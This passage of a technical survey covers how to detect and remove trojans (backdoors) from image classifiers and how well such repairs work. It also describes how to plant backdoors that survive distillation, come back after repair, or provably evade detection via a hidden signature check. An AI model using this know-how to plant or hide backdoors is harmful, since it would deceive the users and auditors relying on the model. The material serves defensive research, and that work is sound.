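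How well pruning worked depended heavily on the layer. In YouTube Face, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, many of which serve both the trojan and the ordinary task. Pruning this layer until attack success fell to 1.6% reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. When Wang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer instead, attack success fell below 1% in all four BadNets networks. They removed at most 8% of the neurons, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points. A defender may have to try several layers to find the best one.

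This kind of pruning also depends on how closely the recovered trigger resembles the true one. In Trojan Square, the recovered trigger activated the trojan neurons only about half as strongly as the true trigger did. Pruning 30% of the neurons cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the true trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair with the recovered trigger would have thought the pruning had mostly worked.

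### Unlearning the trigger

Wang and colleagues got better results by retraining the network to ignore the recovered trigger, which they call unlearning. They took a 10% sample of the clean training data, or all of it for PubFig, which has few images. They stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of these images, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on the full set for one pass. They also tried the same training on clean images alone.

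Attack success rate of the true trigger, and clean accuracy, in Wang and colleagues:

| Network | Attack success before | After unlearning | After training on clean images only | Accuracy before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 98.5%, 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 96.5%, 92.9% |
| YouTube Face | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% | 97.5%, 97.9% |
| PubFig | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 95.7%, 97.4% |
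| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 70.8%, 79.2% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4%, 78.8% |

Unlearning reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% or less in every network. In the BadNets networks, this clearly depended on the recovered trigger, since retraining on clean images alone hardly weakened the trojan. In the Trojan Attack networks, clean images alone accounted for most or all of the reduction, so unlearning's success there is weak evidence that it works with a poorly recovered trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that those trojans are fragile because they depend on a few specially adjusted neurons, whereas BadNets spreads its changes over all the layers.

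Unlearning takes more computation than pruning, but Wang and colleagues report that it takes one to two orders of magnitude less than training from scratch. The training algorithm determines which weights change, so the defender doesn't have to choose a layer. Four of the six networks became more accurate after unlearning, but the traffic sign network lost 3.6 points of accuracy, more than it lost from pruning the last convolutional layer.

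Both repairs require a usable trigger, and Neural Cleanse often fails to find one when the trigger is an image warp or changes with the input. A defender therefore also needs ways to find trojan neurons without a trigger.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found a way to reveal a trojan by making small changes to a network's weights. They multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to one, chosen to increase the loss on clean images as much as possible. A trojaned network made more mistakes than a clean one when the changes had the same maximum size. It gave most of the misclassified images the target label, although none contained the trigger.

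For example, suppose on a typical clean image, a trojan neuron's weighted inputs add up to 1.0 and its bias is −1.1. The total is −0.1, which the non-linear function turns into zero, so the neuron is inactive. If the weights increase by 40% and the bias shrinks by 40%, the weighted inputs become 1.4 and the bias becomes −0.66, so the neuron outputs 0.74. Later layers then raise the target label's score, as they would if the image contained the trigger.

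The change can activate this neuron because its inputs and bias nearly cancel out. If both were negative, multiplying them by 0.6 or 1.4 would keep them negative, so the neuron would stay inactive unless changes in earlier layers also altered its inputs.

Adversarial neuron pruning, or ANP, searches for a set of neurons to remove so that the network stays accurate even under the worst such changes:

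minimise over m: α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α)·[max over δ and ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)]

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, and L is the average loss on the defender's clean images. The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The relative changes to each neuron's weights and bias are δ and ξ, and each must lie between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. The second penalises neurons that can raise the loss when their weights and biases change slightly. The number α balances the two terms, and Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4.

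The search starts with every mask value at 1. Each round first adjusts δ and ξ to raise the loss, then adjusts m to lower the whole expression. After 2,000 rounds, the defender prunes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2. The remaining neurons keep their original weights, and the method needs no fine-tuning.

Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard average and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. The rescaling can cancel changes to the weights and bias, so in these networks ANP changes the scale and shift instead.

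Wu and Wang tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 4,810 neurons and gave the defender 500 clean images. Learning 4,810 mask values requires much less data than retraining the network's 11 million weights.

Attack success rates in Wu and Wang, averaged over five runs:

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97% | 11.70% | 5.34% | 0.45% |
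| Blended trigger | 100% | 47.17% | 65.39% | 0.46% |
| Input-aware, one target | 98.49% | 0.99% | 20.73% | 0.88% |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 92.88% | 1.36% | 32.36% | 0.86% |
| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 99.94% | 12.51% | 3.40% | 3.98% |
| Stripes (Barni and colleagues) | 94.26% | 0.40% | 0.32% | 0.28% |
| Average loss of clean accuracy | – | 3.53 points | 2.00 points | 1.47 points |

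ANP removed five of the six trojans almost completely, including the blended trigger, which fine-pruning left with a success rate of 65.39%. The loss of accuracy varied between networks, and in the BadNets network accuracy fell from 93.73% to 90.20%, more than with fine-pruning.

How well fine-tuning removes a trojan depends heavily on how much the defender lets it change the network. Fine-tuning did much better against BadNets here than in Wang and colleagues' tests, where it left more than 93% of the attack's success. Wu and Wang trained for 2,000 steps, while Wang and colleagues made one pass through a sample of the data. With twice the step size, fine-tuning cut the success rate of BadNets to 2.95% and that of the blended trigger to 10.20%, but average accuracy fell by seven points.

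ANP pruned 233 neurons in the network with the blended trigger, about 5% of the total. To confirm that the worst-case changes singled out these neurons, Wu and Wang learned a mask without those changes, and no mask value came close to zero. Pruning the neurons with the lowest values still weakened the trojan, but removing more than 5% of the neurons also damaged accuracy.

Like Wang and colleagues, they also found that the results depend on which layer is pruned. In a small digit network, pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer cut attack success to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. Pruning 150 neurons in a later, fully connected layer was less effective and reduced accuracy to 92.48%.

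The search can be too weak or too strong. The blended-trigger attack still succeeded 65% of the time when ε was 0.1 and each round used a single step to find the worst changes. Ten steps brought this down to 0.9%. With ε at 0.4, one step was enough, but ten steps left the attack succeeding 31% of the time. Wu and Wang explain that very strong changes make many ordinary neurons sensitive too, so the trojan neurons are harder to pick out. A defender without the trigger can't tell whether the search is too weak or too strong. Wu and Wang suggest planting a known trojan, choosing settings that remove it, and using the same settings for the unknown one.

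Other teams have found ANP less reliable. *TARE* (2026) used it to prune as much as possible without losing more than two points of accuracy. The attack success rate afterwards still averaged 51%, and the trojan was gone in only 3 of 14 cases. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports an average attack success rate of 32% after ANP but a median of 9%, and fine-pruning did about as well. An average so far above the median suggests that ANP removes many trojans but fails badly on others.

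### Traces of poisoned images in a neuron's statistics

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, examined each neuron's values before the non-linear function is applied. Over many images, an ordinary neuron's values roughly follow a bell curve, whether or not the images contain the trigger. A trojan neuron's values form two separate humps, one for clean images and one for triggered images.

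A defender who has the poisoned training set can look for the two humps. Zheng and colleagues rescale each neuron's values to the same variance and calculate the entropy of the result, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A bell curve has the highest possible entropy for a given variance, and two humps lower it, so the method prunes neurons whose entropy is unusually low for their layer.

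A defender with only the finished network and some clean images cannot produce the second hump. But batch normalisation stores each neuron's average and variance from training, when the data included poisoned images. Zheng and colleagues compare these stored values with the ones they measure on clean images:

D = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − u)²)/(2s²) − 1/2

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation on clean images, and u and s are the stored values. D is zero if the two pairs match. On CIFAR-10, the method prunes a neuron if its D is more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer.

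Suppose a trojan neuron's values average 0 on clean images and 10 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If 10% of the training images carried the trigger, the stored average would be 1 and the stored variance 10, which gives a D of 0.75. If only 0.1% carried it, the stored variance would be about 1.1 and D about 0.002. An attacker who poisons very few images therefore leaves much less evidence in the stored statistics.

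An attacker who uploads a finished model could erase the trace by replacing the stored values with ones from clean images, then adjusting the layer's scale and shift so that the network gives the same outputs as before. Zheng and colleagues tested only attacks that poison the training data, and did not consider attackers who edit the weights.

The method worked well against those attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, comparing the stored values cut the success rates of seven attacks to between 0.6% and 7.0%. After ANP, an all-to-all version of BadNets still succeeded 86% of the time, and a trigger that looks like a reflection in glass succeeded 27% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, WaNet's warp succeeded 87% of the time after ANP and 0.01% of the time after Zheng and colleagues' method. The reflection trigger was harder to remove there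 and still succeeded 24% of the time.

The comparison also takes very little compute, because the defender only runs some images through the network once. It took 0.39 seconds, while ANP took 26 seconds. Ten clean images were enough to remove several of the trojans.

### Making the network forget its ordinary task

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) finds trojan neurons by first damaging the rest of the network. The method trains the network to increase its loss on a few clean images until it does no better than guessing. This mostly destroys what the network uses for its ordinary task and leaves the trojan largely intact. The damaged network tends to give every clean image the trojan's target label, so the defender can also identify that label.

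The defender then tries to restore accuracy while leaving the damaged weights as they are, only scaling down each filter by a mask value between 0 and 1. The filters that end up with the lowest mask values are likely to belong to the trojan, and the defender prunes them from the original, undamaged network.

Li, Lyu and colleagues explain that the network reuses its trojan neurons to make up for the lost ordinary features. Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation. If the damaged network labels nearly everything as the target, turning down the filters that push towards the target would lower the loss.

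The damage and recovery steps have to work at different levels of detail. When the recovery step could adjust individual weights, it mostly reversed the damage and didn't expose the trojan. Recovery alone did not lower the attack success rate either.

With 500 clean images, the new method cut average attack success over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 5.0%, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. ANP reduced average attack success to 14.3%, and fine-pruning reduced it to 56.5%. Much of ANP's average came from one attack that makes the trojan's features coincide with ordinary ones, and which still succeeded 75% of the time after ANP. To remove a BadNets trojan, the new method pruned 41 neurons and ANP pruned 94.

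More clean data sometimes made the repair worse. With 5,000 images instead of 500, accuracy fell below 30% in some tests. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that the method misclassifies ordinary neurons as trojan neurons when the trigger covers the whole picture. They also report that it works less well at poisoning rates of 1% or lower and on small, efficient network designs.

### A mask and its inverse

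Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, look for two opposite ways to prune the same network. One mask should remove the trojan and keep the ordinary task, and its inverse should remove the ordinary task and keep the trojan. Neurons that both tasks need stay in both versions, so the method does not assume that every neuron belongs to one task or the other. It works as follows:

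1. Use clean images to learn a first mask. The network with this mask should agree with the original, and the network with the inverse mask should disagree.
2. For each clean image, search for a change that makes the original network give a different answer. The network with the inverse mask must give that same wrong answer. It has lost much of its ability to do the ordinary task, so the change probably makes use of the trojan.
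3. Adjust the mask so that the pruned network classifies the changed images as the original network classified the unchanged ones.

The second step replaces trigger inversion. It can produce a different change for every image, which suits triggers that vary from picture to picture.

Dunnett and colleagues compared this method with nine others in 288 test cases, covering eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. FT-SAM and SAU in the table are recent methods that retrain the network instead of pruning it.

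Median attack success rate in Dunnett and colleagues, with the median share of clean accuracy lost in brackets:

| Method | 2 clean images per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5% (3.2%) | 6.0% (6.2%) | 12.4% (0.4%) |
| ANP | 51.4% (0.0%) | 25.2% (0.0%) | 16.7% (0.0%) |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 71.1% (0.0%) | 80.6% (0.0%) | 80.6% (0.0%) |
| Invertible masks | 5.6% (17.3%) | 4.7% (9.8%) | 4.2% (6.5%) |
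| FT-SAM | 4.6% (19.0%) | 4.8% (3.6%) | 3.3% (0.0%) |
| SAU | 1.9% (23.5%) | 2.0% (11.6%) | 2.3% (4.5%) |

Of the pruning methods, invertible masks left the lowest attack success but also lowered accuracy the most. Dunnett and colleagues call the extra loss marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 17.3% when the defender has two images per class. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM removed slightly more of the trojan than invertible masks did, and its median accuracy loss was zero.

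Among the older methods, fine-pruning, from 2018, left less of the trojan than the later ANP and reconstructive neuron pruning at every amount of data. Reconstructive neuron pruning did far worse than in tests by its designers, Li, Lyu and colleagues. They had named a 1% poisoning rate and EfficientNet, a small network design, as weaknesses of the method, and at least half of the 288 cases involved one or both.

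Attack success rate alone doesn't show whether a repair worked, because a repaired network might stop classifying a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign but still not recognise it as a stop sign. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also scored how far each method fell short of restoring the correct answer, with lower scores being better. With ten images per class, invertible masks scored 28.5, compared with 33.7 for FT-SAM and 56.1 for fine-pruning. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better than invertible masks, scoring 15.5 against 21.2.

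All these methods were designed for convolutional networks, and there is much less evidence on vision transformers. Dunnett and colleagues adapted theirs by pruning some of the numbers a transformer uses to represent each patch of the image. On traffic signs, this left median attack success below 7% for BadNets and for a trigger that reduces the number of colour shades, but input-aware triggers still succeeded about 70% of the time. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes an attack that implants a trojan in a vision transformer by editing its weights. The trojan survived fine-pruning, which reached its accuracy limit after removing 3.49% of the neurons it was allowed to prune.

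## Is the trojan gone after the model is repaired?

Suppose a defender repairs the road-sign network, and the yellow sticker now succeeds 1% of the time. The defender can't tell from this attack success rate whether the repair erased the trojan or only weakened the network's response to that exact sticker. If it only weakened the response, a slightly different sticker or a little more training would bring the trojan back.

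### Repairs tested on the same attacks

A repair has clearly failed if the original trigger still works, and defences have mixed results even on this basic test. *BackdoorBench* ran 16 defences against 12 attacks at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and four network designs. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, most defences weakened most trojans without a large loss of accuracy. Trojans triggered by BadNets patches were easy to remove, but those with blended triggers resisted most defences on all four datasets. Most defences did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet than on the other datasets.

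Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, the Neural Cleanse repair and NAD worked worst at moderate poisoning rates. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then trains the original to imitate the copy. *BackdoorBench* suggests that a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. The results of ANP and I-BAU varied less across poisoning rates. I-BAU searches for patterns that fool the network and trains it to ignore them.

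The pruning methods were very sensitive to their settings. ANP and the two methods of Zheng and colleagues also rely on batch normalisation, which standard vision transformers don't have. *BackdoorBench* gave the fine-tuning methods 5% of the training images, so it doesn't show how they perform with fewer. Having fewer images weakened fine-pruning and ANP in Dunnett and colleagues' tests.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, used the *BackdoorBench* software to compare six repair methods on seven trojaned CIFAR-10 networks. The average attack success rate after repair was 2.1% for SAU, 2.4% for FST, 4.4% for FT-SAM, 6.8% for I-BAU, 29.0% for NAD and 57.2% for Neural Cleanse. FST resets the network's final layer and fine-tunes the whole network. Four of the trojans had exactly the same success rate before and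 after Neural Cleanse, which suggests that it didn't detect them and so left those networks unchanged.

This ranking doesn't carry over to larger datasets. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, repaired ImageNet networks using 1% of the data. After repair with SAU, a BadNets trojan still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Fine-pruning removed the trojan, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 70.2%. Fine-tuning cut the trojan's success rate to 0.7%, but accuracy fell to 52.5%. Neither fine-tuning nor fine-pruning had much effect on a trojan with a blended trigger.

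Abad and colleagues also found large losses of accuracy in more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, attacks on networks repaired with I-BAU succeeded about 25% of the time on average at every poisoning rate from 0.5% to 20%, but accuracy was only about 39%. NAD left attack success between 21% and 33% and accuracy between 62% and 65%. BadExpert, which screens pictures as they arrive, kept accuracy above 80% but stopped few attacks. I-BAU also reduced the accuracy of networks that had no trojan to 39.6%, so repairing every downloaded model as a precaution could make clean ones much less accurate.

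On the full ImageNet dataset, NAD and I-BAU reduced accuracy to almost zero. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, and acknowledge that this probably understates how well some of them work. But a defender without the trigger couldn't tune the settings by measuring attack success. When the team repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences.

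### Altering the trigger

Zhu and colleagues looked inside repaired networks for traces of the trojan. They used the true trigger to identify the trojan neurons in each layer, then measured how closely these neurons' activations on triggered images matched those in the original trojaned network. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is

BEC = average over layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

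S_repaired is the similarity between the repaired and trojaned networks, and S_clean is the similarity between a clean network and the trojaned one. The coefficient is 1 if the repair changed nothing and 0 if the neurons now behave as they do in a clean network. FST had a high coefficient despite its low attack success rate. Resetting the final layer can disconnect the trojan neurons from the target label without changing how they respond to the trigger.

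The team then tried to make the trojans work again without changing the repaired networks. They started from the original trigger and searched for one small extra pattern that, when added to any triggered picture, would make the network give the target label. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. In one version of the attack, the attacker has the repaired network's weights. In another, the attacker can only submit pictures and read the scores, with up to 10,000 queries per picture.

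Average attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in Zhu and colleagues:

| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, using weights | Altered trigger, using queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

An attacker may not need access to the defender's network. Zhu and colleagues repaired trojaned networks with three of the methods, found a pattern that worked on those, and tried it on networks repaired with the other three. Average success was between 70% and 99.5% for five of the six repair methods. The figures printed for the sixth, FT-SAM, are identical to the I-BAU figures from the weights-based attack, so they are probably a copying error.

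However, the same search works on networks that never had a trojan. On CIFAR-10, the attack using weights succeeded 85% of the time on clean networks and 94% on repaired ones, and the attack using queries succeeded 57% and 60% of the time. Most of the success in the table may therefore come from ordinary weaknesses that any attacker could exploit with a universal adversarial perturbation. The Tiny-ImageNet results are better evidence that part of the trojan remained. The attack using weights succeeded 40% of the time on clean networks and 71% on repaired ones, and the attack using queries 14% and 41%.

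As a countermeasure, Zhu and colleagues tried adding random noise to every input image. With the most noise they tested, accuracy fell to 67–70%, and the attack still succeeded 57–75% of the time. They also suggest designing repairs that lower both the coefficient and the attack success rate, but they note that a defender can't optimise the coefficient directly because calculating it requires the true trigger and a clean network for comparison.

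### Relearning from a few poisoned images

If a repair has removed a trojan, the trigger should be about as hard to teach to the repaired network as to a clean one. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by training repaired CIFAR-10 networks for five passes on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. They kept the number this low because a clean network would have learned the trojan from even ten BadNets images.

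They also repaired some networks by training them on images containing the true trigger, with correct labels. A real defender can't do this, but it shows what a thorough repair looks like.

Results for a ResNet-18 network with 5% of its training data poisoned, averaged over the four attacks in Min and colleagues:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attack success after further training |
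|---|---|---|---|
| Never trojaned | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM (Min and colleagues' own method) | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |

Before the further training, a network repaired with FST looked as good as one that had never had a trojan. A single poisoned image among the 1,000 then brought a blended trojan back to 99.9%. The clean networks went through the same training, so this is stronger evidence of a remaining trojan than the altered triggers provide. The effect was smaller in some other networks. For example, a BadNets trojan recovered to only 18% in a ResNet-50 repaired with I-BAU.

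To restore a trojan this way, an attacker has to get poisoned images into the data for a later round of training. That could happen if a company repairs a downloaded model and then adapts it using pictures from the web. Min and colleagues also built an attack for someone who can't change the deployed network. They trained a small second network to add a faint pattern to each triggered picture, so that the repaired network would respond as it would after the further training. This raised attack success by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on clean networks. The attacker needs a copy of the repaired network to train the second one. A second network trained against one repair succeeded 32% of the time against others.

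Min and colleagues explain the relearning by mixing the weights of the trojaned and repaired networks:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

One test mixes the trojaned network's weights with the repaired network's in varying proportions. With most repairs, attack success was already above 20% when slightly more than half of the mixture came from the trojaned network. After repair with the true trigger, attack success stayed low until the trojaned network's share passed 80%. The ordinary repairs seem to stop just past the point where the trigger fails, so a little training can undo them.

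Their own method, path-aware minimization (PAM), tries to move the weights further away. At each step it calculates the loss at a point part of the way back towards the trojaned network, where the trojan is stronger, and uses the result to update the repaired network:

minimise over W: L(W + ρ·(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖)

L is the loss on clean images and on images with a recovered trigger, all correctly labelled, and ρ sets how far back to look. PAM kept attack success below 5% on CIFAR-10 after the further training. It lowered accuracy by about two points there and by almost five on Tiny-ImageNet, where attack success rose back to 7.5%.

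PAM would probably fail against Yang and colleagues' checkerboard attack, because it gets its triggers from BTI-DBF, which failed to find that attack's target. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have to choose ρ by watching clean accuracy, as they also suggest.

### The TrojAI removal rounds

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, ran a competition for trojan detectors and added trojan removal to it in its second phase. Reese and colleagues describe the main score, fidelity, as

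fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before)

A repair's fidelity is the fraction of the attack success rate (ASR) it removes times the fraction of accuracy it keeps. If a repair cuts ASR from 95% to 19% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a network with no trojan, the first factor is set to 1, so any loss of accuracy lowers the score.

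Image results from Reese and colleagues:

| Method | Attack success after | Accuracy, trojaned networks | Accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(Elsewhere, Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94.)

PSMA, the most successful of the three, is a separate network that leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. It compares the activations for each incoming picture with those for up to 300 reference pictures, then either rejects the picture or corrects the activations. The trojan stays in the classifier, so anyone who copies the classifier without PSMA gets a working trojan. Training PSMA took 288 traffic-sign networks, half of them trojaned, a collection most defenders don't have. It needs few reference pictures,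 though, and judged 81% of pictures correctly with one and 90% with 300. When the reference pictures came from a different kind of image, attack success rose from 18% to 29%.

Other TrojAI teams did change the weights. SEAM trains the network on clean images with random labels until it forgets both its ordinary task and the trojan, then retrains it on the ordinary task with correct labels. ETF-FT replaces the final layer with a fixed, highly symmetric set of weights and fine-tunes the rest. MergeGuard merges neighbouring layers to remove the layers that contain trojan neurons.

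Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. They write that the programme's methods can reduce the threat, but that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They recommend combining a lightweight filter for suspicious pictures with a repair of the model.

### Reusing a poisoned model with clean data

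A defender can also use the suspect network to train a new one. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network starts from fresh weights and learns to match a "teacher" network's class probabilities on a set of images. If those images are clean, the trigger never appears in the student's training, so the student has no opportunity to copy the teacher's response to it. Lee and colleagues confirmed this for four common attacks on ImageNet. Each attack succeeded more than 97% of the time on a ResNet-50 teacher and less than 1% of the time on the student.

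They then designed a trojan that survives distillation by using a trigger that already occurs in clean images. One version works as follows:

1. Take the 4-by-4-pixel patch in the bottom-right corner of each image in a sample of the training set.
2. Find the patch that has the closest matches in 5% of the images.
3. Give those images the target label, without changing their pixels, and train the teacher.
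4. To attack, paste the chosen patch into the corner of any picture.

A second version uses broad, gradual patterns of light and colour as the trigger instead of a corner patch, and relabels 3% of the images. In both versions, some clean images naturally resemble the trigger. The teacher's predictions on these images are biased towards the target label, and the student learns the same bias.

Both versions succeeded almost 100% of the time on the teacher and more than 96% on the student. The attack makes the teacher less accurate, because the relabelled images are ordinary pictures that it now gets wrong. The teacher's accuracy was 73.1% with the patch and 74.6% with the second version, compared with 76.7% for a clean network. A buyer might not notice the difference without a clean network to compare it with.

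The trojan passed to the student only when the distillation images included the target class. In tests with 50 ImageNet classes, attack success was at least 94.7% with that class included and zero without it. Leaving it out isn't a practical defence if the student must recognise every class. In a smaller student, giving less weight to the teacher's answers cut the patch version's success from 95% to 53%, but the second version still succeeded 95% of the time.

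Direct repairs had mixed success against these trojans. In the ResNet-50, the second version still succeeded at least 99.8% of the time after each of five repairs, including fine-pruning and SAU. CLP, a pruning method that needs no images, removed the patch version completely.

### Repairing or retraining

The most reliable way to remove a trojan is to discard the network and train a new one from random weights on trusted data, because nothing passes from the old network to the new one. Min and colleagues' clean networks approximate the result on CIFAR-10. They were one to two and a half points more accurate than the repaired networks, and the further training barely affected them. The advantage is probably greater on ImageNet, where repairs reduce accuracy far more, but training there is also much more expensive.

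A defender can retrain the network if they have enough trusted, labelled images and computing power. Someone who paid a service to train a network still has the original dataset and could train it again elsewhere. A developer who trained on downloaded images can't fully trust them and would first have to screen out the poison. Some clean-label attacks make that very difficult. In Abad and colleagues' tests, Metasift, which selects a clean subset of the data before training, was the only defence that worked on the full ImageNet dataset. It kept accuracy between 66% and 80% and attack success at or below 1%. On CIFAR-100 it failed, with accuracy below 13%.

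Someone who downloaded a finished model usually lacks the data to retrain it, but can repair it, filter its inputs or look for another model, whose history may be just as unclear. Someone with many clean images but no labels can use distillation, because the teacher model provides the labels. A customer with only query access can neither repair nor retrain the model.

Repair makes most sense when the defender has no clean replacement and the likely attacker can use only the original trigger. It is a poor choice if the model will be trained further on outside data, because a few poisoned images could restore the trojan. Retraining removes that risk, but an attacker who has the new network's weights could still search for a pattern that fools it, as Zhu and colleagues did with clean networks.

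## Can a trojan be provably undetectable?

A trojan that evades every known detector may still be visible to a new one, as the Trojan Detection Challenge showed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a trojan that evades all detectors, including those not yet invented. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

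### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a classifier. An honest training algorithm takes a dataset and returns a classifier h. The attacker's algorithm returns a trojaned classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The alteration may differ from one input to the next, as in the input-aware attack.

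Suppose a tester receives one of these classifiers and runs a test A, which outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be trojaned. The trojan is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] |

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that the attacker can raise by using a longer key. A negligible difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such fraction as n grows. This is a very demanding standard. A test that flagged 51% of trojaned models and 50% of honest ones, however long the key, would show that the trojan is detectable.

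Measuring accuracy on clean images is itself an efficient test, so an undetectable trojan cannot noticeably lower clean accuracy.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define two main versions of undetectability. A trojan is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it by only submitting inputs and reading the network's answers. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true even when the test can also read the network's design and all its weights.

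### A trojan that checks a digital signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which people use to prove who wrote a message. The signer can sign any message with a private key, and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The attacker adds a signature check to a finished classifier. For a classifier with two classes, each input is split into a message w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a part σ that may hold a signature:

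h̃(w, y, σ) = the class that y stands for, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. The attacker could store a 512-bit signature in the lowest bit of each of 512 values, changing each value by at most one brightness level out of 255. The picture would look the same to a person.

The trojaned classifier gives the same answer as the original on every input that lacks a valid signature. A tester who can only submit pictures would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist, which is true if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on their existence. The construction works for any classifier, and the attacker doesn't need the training data.

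A signature is valid for only one message, so seeing triggered pictures doesn't help anyone else make a new one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this property non-replicability. A yellow sticker on a stop sign lacks it, because anyone who sees the sticker can copy it.

A defender who can read the weights may notice the signature check, and the paper does not prove that they can't. But even this defender can't find an input that sets off the trojan, because the network contains only the public key. Trigger inversion would therefore fail, although the defender could still discard the model or try to cut out the check.

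Fine-tuning may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to make any network immune to it by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy, so it never changes the vote. Every gradient is then zero, and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. A defender would notice that fine-tuning had no effect but would not have removed the trojan.

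The basic version suits a picture that the attacker uploads as a file, because printing and photographing it would scramble the lowest bits. The paper notes that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some noise.

### Hiding a trojan from someone who can read the weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for a much narrower class of models. Their main example is a training method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer:

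h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The method draws the hidden weights gᵢ from a normal distribution and the offsets bᵢ at random, then trains only the output weights wᵢ. The classifier picks one of two classes based on the sign of the sum.

The attacker chooses a secret pattern s and draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution, in which gᵢ·s is always very close to a whole number plus a half. To trigger the trojan, the attacker adds s to the input. Suppose gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 for some neuron, which gives a cosine of 0.81. If gᵢ·s is 3.5, adding s raises the total to 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. The cosine changes sign in every neuron, so the sum also changes sign and the classifier switches to the other class.

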